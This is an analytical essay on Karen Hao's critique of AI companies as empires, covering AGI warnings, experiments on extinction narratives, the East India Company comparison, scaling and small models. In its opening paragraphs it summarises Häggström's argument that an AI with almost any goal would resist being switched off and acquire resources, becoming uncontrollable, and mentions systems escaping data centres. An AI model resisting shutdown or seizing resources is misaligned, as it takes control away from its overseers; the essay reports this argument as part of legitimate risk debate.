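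Whether the warnings are correct is a separate question. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024), a mathematician who sympathizes mainly with AI safety, argues that critics should start with this question, because calls to stop talking about extinction make sense only if the risk is negligible. He argues that evolution is unlikely to have produced the best possible intelligence in humans, so machines could exceed it. An AI with almost any goal would have reasons to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources, since both would help it achieve that goal. If its goals differed from ours, it could become an opponent that people could not control.

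This reasoning does not require an agreed definition of intelligence, only that a machine has the abilities relevant to taking control. Hao's point about definitions therefore weakens a company's promise to deliver AGI much more than it weakens warnings about dangerous AI. Häggström admits that nobody has proved that such systems would develop dangerous goals, though he thinks it would be foolish to ignore the possibility.

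Tom Johnson, the technical writer behind I'd Rather Be Writing, thought Hao's doubts about AGI made her account of OpenAI's internal struggles one-sided. He has a point, because the people who argued about how to control AGI look deluded if it is mostly a story that Altman tells, but some of them look prudent if it is a real prospect. But a correct warning about AGI would not entitle a company to underpay workers or take people's data, and it might be a better argument for putting the company under public control.

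### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Hao applies the distraction claim to lawmakers. She told Democracy Now! that when senators asked Altman in 2023 about jobs, copyright and the environment, he directed their attention to future systems that might escape from data centres. By 2025 he was asking for light regulation so that America could beat China. The change suggests that Altman chose his warnings to suit the moment, and that he could use fear of China as effectively as fear of extinction.

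Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, describe the general claim as a causal chain in which talk of existential risk increases investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate and turns politicians towards future systems, all of which takes attention from present harms. They argue that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment and probably caused much of the alarm too. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but the objection is sound because investment and alarm may have risen together from a common cause.

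The claim also depends on the assumption that total attention to AI is fixed. Häggström points out that alarm about extinction could instead make people take every problem with AI more seriously, including bias and effects on wages.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five headlines and short summaries about existential risks, another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about benefits. A control group read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, or how much they would matter. The table shows how the ratings of people who read about existential risks differed from the control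 group's.

| What people rated | Scale | First result | Result in Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (Study 1) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (Study 2), not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (Study 2), borderline | +0.11, not significant |

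After adjusting for the large number of hypotheses they tested, Hoes and Gilardi found that the headlines clearly made people think AI more capable of catastrophe. The only result that suggests the headlines distracted people from immediate harms is a fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of those harms. It narrowly missed significance, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051, and did not recur in the larger third study. In that study, people in every group also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms more likely.

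This is good evidence against the idea that a few frightening headlines make people stop caring about bias or jobs. It doesn't show what years of such coverage would do. The experiments also didn't test how senators, editors or foundations choose which hearing to hold, which story to run or which project to fund. Someone can rate two problems as equally serious and still have time for only one. Hoes was more cautious than the paper's title, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, also treats the effects on funding and regulation as open questions.

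The evidence about institutions is thinner. Häggström cites a 2023 study by Erich Grunewald of what happened after extinction warnings were widely reported that spring. Attention and resources for AI ethics, the field concerned with present harms, seemed to rise over the rest of the year. But ChatGPT had made every question about AI more prominent, so the warnings may have had little to do with the rise. Governments differed in which risks they addressed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic misuse, while the British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later concentrated on extreme risks.

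Warnings of extinction may not hold the public's attention effectively. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argued that such warnings have failed to produce sustained public pressure. Concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health.

Both camps now worry about distraction. Emily Bender, one of Gebru's co-authors, and the sociologist Alex Hanna devoted an episode of their podcast, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (2026), to criticising Senator Bernie Sanders for hosting a panel on AI's existential threat. Sanders has spent his career on wages and corporate power, and one panel probably hasn't made him neglect them. Some safety advocates fear that the popular backlash over jobs and data centres will draw effort away from the largest risks, according to Qureshi's summary of an interview.

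### Recent evidence on AGI and its dangers

Hao told Democracy Now! in 2025 that there was "no scientific evidence that we can actually develop AGI". That claim has become harder to defend. In 2026, Goedecke mentioned huge breakthroughs AI had already made in mathematics, and autonomous laboratories that people were setting up in the hope of similar breakthroughs in medicine.

Breakthroughs of this kind weaken the case for treating AGI as mere rhetoric. They do not show that AGI has arrived, since OpenAI defines it in terms of economically valuable work, and mathematics is a small part of that work. They also do not show that the promised cures and repaired climate will follow, or that workers and communities should bear the burden of pursuing them. They may make the companies' justification more persuasive, since people are more likely to make sacrifices for a promise that seems to be coming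 true.

Evidence about the danger is harder to interpret. Goedecke thinks the behaviour of current AI agents seems to vindicate many of the doomers' early worries, but he also thinks today's language models are much more human-like than the alien minds in their scenarios. Kokotajlo puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 70 percent, according to The Diary Of A CEO. He and Coxon have both seen a leading company from the inside, which makes their warnings worth hearing, but the warnings are still forecasts.

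Outsiders can hardly check the warnings or the reassurances. Hao told Drilled that nobody can audit the companies' claims about their systems without knowing how the companies built and tested them. She complained that the public has a false picture of what the systems can do, and secrecy could hide a danger as easily as a weakness.

Häggström wrote in 2024 that the leading companies wanted to give AI goals that match human values, but that nobody had yet presented a convincing plan for doing so. Many people in AI safety therefore thought that AI progress itself might have to slow down.

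If the companies agreed to stop training and did so, their warnings would hardly serve to justify their power. Hao's argument fits better if they carry on because each trusts itself more than its rivals. Even a sincere and possibly correct warning then helps leave a few firms in control of the technology.

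## Whether the comparison with empires holds and whether the scale was necessary

OpenAI has said little in response to Hao. After her critical profile appeared in 2020, the company refused to speak to her for three years. It agreed at first to cooperate with the book and negotiated with her for almost six months. Then, as Deck recounts, it withdrew an invitation to interview employees at its San Francisco headquarters. Hao had held off contacting staff during the talks, and she came to wonder whether OpenAI had prolonged the talks to keep her from doing so. Late in 2025 she told Big Think that the company "has not responded at all" to the published book.

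Altman posted about Hao's book on X shortly before publication, without naming her. He wrote that OpenAI had taken part in only two of the forthcoming books, and praised their authors, Keach Hagey and Ashlee Vance, for trying to get things right when "some people are so intent on twisting things", according to Mashable's *'Empire of AI' author on OpenAI's cult of AGI* (2025). The quoted remarks don't identify any errors in Hao's book. Hagey had access to Altman, his family and his friends, and her biography still describes much the same pattern of dishonesty. Transformer found that Hao corroborated virtually everything in Hagey's biography. This makes it hard to believe that Hao twisted the story of Altman's conduct, although a biography of Altman cannot confirm her claim that AI companies behave like empires.

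### The industry's case

The companies' answer to the substance of Hao's argument has to come from what their executives say elsewhere. They first point to AI's benefits. Altman said in 2019 that AI could eliminate poverty, solve climate change and cure a great deal of disease. Those are promises, but people plainly already find the products useful. De Haro notes in *How AI Companies Became Empires* that ChatGPT reached about 100 million users within weeks and now has hundreds of millions of regular users.

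Hao follows the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson in holding that technological revolutions tend to set back people without power. Transformer objects that technology has, over time, lengthened lives, reduced child mortality and raised living standards in every part of society. Both may be right, because these gains can take several generations, and a data worker in Nairobi may not live to see them. A company can also be both useful and imperial, just as Britain ruled India as a colony while building railways that a great many Indians used.

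Altman argues for scale on the grounds that deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on data, "got predictably better with scale". Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues measured this improvement in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They found that if data and model size grow together, a model's error in predicting text is proportional to computing power raised to the power of −0.05. Doubling the computing power therefore reduces the error by only about 3 percent, and a 10 percent reduction takes roughly eight times as much computing power. The gains are small, but a company can forecast them, which helps it raise money for a model it has not yet built.

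The companies can also point out that host countries choose the investment. Hao agrees that many developing countries want data centres. In Culver's *Age of the tech empires* (2026), she suggests that their governments either do not realise how much they are giving up or have learned from colonial history to offer their resources to richer countries. Her appeal to colonial history is hard to test, because any agreement can be read as evidence of domination. A minister who wants jobs and investment may just disagree with her. But a government can agree to something its citizens would reject, as Uruguay's did when it kept Google's water figures secret. Daniel Pena, who sued to get those figures, told Hao that such projects come for "cheap water, tax-free land, and very poorly paid jobs". If he is right, the host country also gains less than it hoped.

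### The East India Company

While writing the book, Hao reread *The Anarchy*, William Dalrymple's history of the British East India Company. The Company is her closest precedent because it was a private business before it became a government. Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600, and for more than a century it traded in India largely by permission of local rulers. In 1765, after its troops won several battles, the Mughal emperor granted it the right to tax Bengal and neighbouring provinces. It used Indian taxes to buy Indian goods and to pay an army that had about 200,000 men by the early nineteenth century. The Crown took over its territories in 1858, after a rebellion.

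Hao compares the relationship between AI companies and the US government to the alliance between the East India Company and the British Crown. In PPC Land's *OpenAI functions as modern empire not company says investigative journalist*, she describes a corporate empire and a national one that were "strategically aligned", and says that the Trump administration treats AI companies as tools for rebuilding American power. She told Big Think that officials probably expect the companies' foreign assets to become American assets one day. She is guessing at the officials' intentions, but the administration's support for the companies is public.

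| | East India Company | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| State backing | Royal charter, trading monopoly, military help | Access to federal land; White House support for Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion building project |
| Bargaining power | Bengali weavers had to deal with the Company's agents | Data workers compete for tasks on a few platforms |
| Place of decision | London | Mostly the American west coast |
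| Armed force | Its own army | None, though armies use their products |
| Territory | Taxed and governed much of India | Own or lease sites but govern nobody |
| Consent of local rulers | Treaties, many of them signed after a defeat | Permits and contracts that governments can refuse |

The rows on force, territory and consent matter most, since they explain how the Company could keep taking from people who objected. AI companies at most resemble the earlier Company, a trader with influence at court. Unpaid activists from a poor neighbourhood in Chile had influence that Bengal's weavers lacked. They got Google's headquarters to send people to talk to them. The government then set up a forum to consult residents about future data centres, according to Analyse Asia.

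Hao told Culver that the companies are more powerful than every country except perhaps the United States. Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon in early 2026 suggests that this exception is a large one. *Missing from the Future*, by the blogger jodi7768, describes how Anthropic resisted the use of its AI for mass domestic surveillance and in unsupervised weapons, and the government labelled it a "supply chain risk". The United States can punish a company that refuses it, and can also buy its products. The introduction to Mahale's interview with Hao, *how the imperial myth of AI's inevitability fuels resource extraction*, mentions reports linking Anthropic to the American bombing of a primary school in Minab, Iran. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he did not know how the military had used Claude and that a human had made the final decision. Even if Claude played a part, Anthropic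 was supplying a military it did not command.

The sociologist Tibor Dessewffy, in *Too early to tell*, calls the book's treatment of the East India Company "sketchy" and notes that it is the only explicit historical parallel Hao draws. The Economist's *OpenAI's Sam Altman is a visionary with a trustworthiness problem* finds many of her concerns about Altman valid but says, without giving a reason, that she "goes too far" in likening AI companies to colonial empires. Transformer argues that comparisons with colonialism and slavery risk trivialising both. Hao had written that the cotton gin "only served to intensify slavery", but her point there is that a machine can strengthen an existing injustice, not that data labelling is equivalent to slavery. Still, readers who hear "empire" think of conquest and famine, and Hao benefits from that association even though she admits that AI companies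 lack the violence.

### Empire or ordinary capitalism

Dessewffy suspects that capitalism explains most of what Hao describes. Venezuelans took labelling work because their economy had collapsed, and AI companies did not cause the collapse. In his view the industry exploits an already unequal world economy and sometimes makes it worse, so critics should separate the harm that AI companies cause from hardship that already existed. He asks whether Hao has put the familiar logic of digital capitalism into more dramatic language.

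Deck is much more sympathetic to the imperial argument, but he gives good evidence for this rival view. Google, Meta and Amazon spent two decades chasing customers all over the world. They signed up users in poorer countries without paying for adequate protection, and Deck holds Facebook complicit in genocide in Myanmar and Ethiopia. None of this required a belief in AGI. jodi7768 likewise replaces Hao's "powerful elite" with "predatory tech lords" looking for new ways to accumulate capital.

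Hao replies that profit alone does not explain the companies' behaviour. She told Analyse Asia that their business logic "is not 100% sound" and that they build ever larger models partly because they believe these will lead to AGI. In Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, she defines colonialism as "the fusion of capitalism and ideology". On that definition, capitalism is part of her explanation rather than an alternative to it. Australian Book Review also links capitalism to empire, calling surveillance capitalism imperial and quoting Shoshana Zuboff's account of it as an economic order that treats human experience as free raw material.

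Years of losses are weak evidence of ideology, however. Investors also funded years of losses at Amazon and Uber, because they expected those companies to dominate a market later. In an interview published in February 2026, Hao told Culver that the AI bubble was "about to implode". That December, OpenAI was seeking money at about eight times the valuation it had when she finished the book. Its investors may yet regret buying shares, but they could want a stake in a company whose value was rising so quickly without believing in AGI.

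Ideology explains more about the early years. As Dessewffy reads Hao's history, OpenAI first built larger models because it thought they led to AGI, and later because of pressure from competitors and investors. There was hardly a market for text generators in 2019, so a company interested only in profit had less reason to bet on them.

Monopoly is a poorer explanation than capitalism. Hao herself told Analyse Asia that the number of competitors is growing and that every billionaire seems to have an AI company. Also, competition law mainly protects customers, while the people she writes about are data workers, artists and neighbours of data centres. Her comparison with empires is most useful here because it raises the question of whether these people could refuse.

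### Whether scaling was a choice

The companies are much more to blame if they could have produced the same benefits at a smaller scale. Hao told Analyse Asia that scaling is "completely scientifically and technically unnecessary". Her main evidence comes from China, where companies looked for cheaper methods after American export controls cut them off from the best chips. The best-known result, a model DeepSeek released in January 2025, performed about as well as OpenAI's and reportedly cost a fraction as much to train. Hao told Mashable that it showed that "none of this is actually necessary".

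DeepSeek may not show that the scale was unnecessary. Hao acknowledges a dispute over whether the company distilled OpenAI's models, which means training its own model on the answers of a stronger one. She replies that OpenAI could have distilled its own models. But OpenAI would have had to build a large model first, so a cheap distilled model does not show that the original could have been built cheaply.

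Hao also argues that money had narrowed the choice of approaches in AI research long before OpenAI existed. Symbolists wanted to write knowledge into machines as rules, while connectionists wanted machines to learn from data through neural networks. Newfield (2025), in *How Do We Escape Today's AI?*, summarises Hao's view that neural networks won more because they suited venture capital than because they were better. But Hao told Culver that in 2012 three researchers used neural networks to recognise images more accurately than anyone had before. Investors were responding to a real success, even if they then left the alternatives short of funding.

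When Analyse Asia asked Hao for the best argument for scaling, she said it had worked and was the most predictable approach. She conceded a good deal by also calling it the "most intellectually lazy yet most time-guaranteed" way to make progress. Scale gave OpenAI speed and some certainty, which were worth more to a company in a race than to the public. The race then left companies with much less choice about whether to scale. Google declared an internal "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and after that a large company that kept its models small would have risked its business. Dessewffy describes scaling as a choice that became a constraint, so OpenAI in 2019 deserves more blame than its rivals in 2023.

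### What small models can do

Hao would rather put the money and talent into smaller systems built for particular tasks. Her main example is the Māori speech project run by Te Hiku Media, a charity that, according to RNZ, belongs to five iwi, or tribes, in the far north of New Zealand. Te Hiku offered a $5,000 prize to the community group that submitted the most recordings. One woman recorded 4,000 phrases, and within ten days Te Hiku had 310 hours of speech with matching text, according to helentodd's *Chicken-and-egg problem* (2022). The contributors still own their recordings.

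Lee reports in *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* that Te Hiku's system transcribes Māori with 92 percent accuracy. Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, told Scoop (2024) that the global companies still lagged behind in Māori pronunciation and did not involve proficient speakers in building their tools. Jones has an interest in promoting his own product, but a local team that knows the language may well do better than a company for which Māori is a tiny market.

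A later project needed even less. Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) describes a synthetic Māori voice trained on under eight hours of good recordings. Its word error rate was 6.78 percent, which is good by industry standards, and it runs locally without an internet connection. Hao also likes AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. DeepMind trained it on a fairly modest number of chips, and its developers won a Nobel Prize. The example is slightly awkward for her because Google owns DeepMind.

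Small data sets can also prevent some of the harm to workers. Hao told Culver that companies need so many content moderators because they scrape the whole English-language internet and then have to filter out the worst of it. Her explanation directly links what happened to Mophat Okinyi in Nairobi to the decision to scale. Nobody had to read about child abuse to build Te Hiku's system, but that system only transcribes speech, so it could not have made up stories about abuse anyway.

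None of these systems can replace a general model. Te Hiku's software cannot explain a legal letter or write a computer program, and nobody can build a special tool for a request that nobody has foreseen. Small models work best when people know the task in advance, have good data and can recognise a right answer. AlphaFold had well over 100,000 known protein structures to learn from. Plenty of work in medicine and language preservation meets these conditions, so Hao is right that much of AI's benefit does not require a giant chatbot. But people who want one system for open-ended tutoring, programming and other tasks need a much larger model.

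Small systems still depend partly on the large companies. Te Hiku built its model with software and chips from NVIDIA, which also supplies the frontier labs. The New Zealand government is funding Te Hiku's language project for seven years, which is the kind of support Hao wants for research outside the companies. But jodi7768 doubts that scattered small models would weaken the powerful, recalling that the early web also promised participation but enriched a few billionaires.

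### Efficiency and total use

General models can be built with less computing power than they once needed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, matching a model that took 100 units of computing power would take about 17 units a year later and fewer than 3 after two years. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and outsiders' estimates had typically been too high. Because Kaplan was the lead author of the scaling laws, his account is good support for Hao's view that better methods could achieve much of what companies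 used scale to achieve.

But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The statements are compatible, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need chips. If OpenAI had waited for models to become efficient, it might have waited longer than these figures suggest, since some of the efficiency came from companies that already had many chips. Scale was probably necessary to get today's general models this soon. That doesn't show that anyone needed them this soon, and the companies chose to move quickly without asking the people who were harmed in the process.

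Greater efficiency has not made the industry smaller. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (November 2026), it estimated that the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year by the middle of 2026. Epoch expects that pace to slow.

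Total computing use is the computing power each task needs multiplied by the number of tasks. If each task needs a sixth as much computing power but people run ten times as many tasks, the total still rises by two thirds. Companies can also use the saved computing power for a more capable model. The economist William Stanley Jevons noticed the same effect in 1865, when more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Electricity use grows more slowly than computing power because newer chips do more work per watt, but it can still grow.

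Hao told Culver that before the AI boom, data centres became more efficient about as fast as companies built new ones, so energy demand in most developed countries stayed flat or fell. The boom ended that balance. Altman now wants 250 gigawatts of data centres by 2033, about 45 times New York City's average power demand, at an estimated cost of $10 trillion. With plans that large, making a model more efficient mostly means running more AI on the same number of power stations.

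Hao therefore cannot rely on efficient Chinese models to protect places like Cerrillos, since cheaper models could lead to more data centres as easily as fewer. Limits on what a company may build or take from the local supply would protect these places more reliably.
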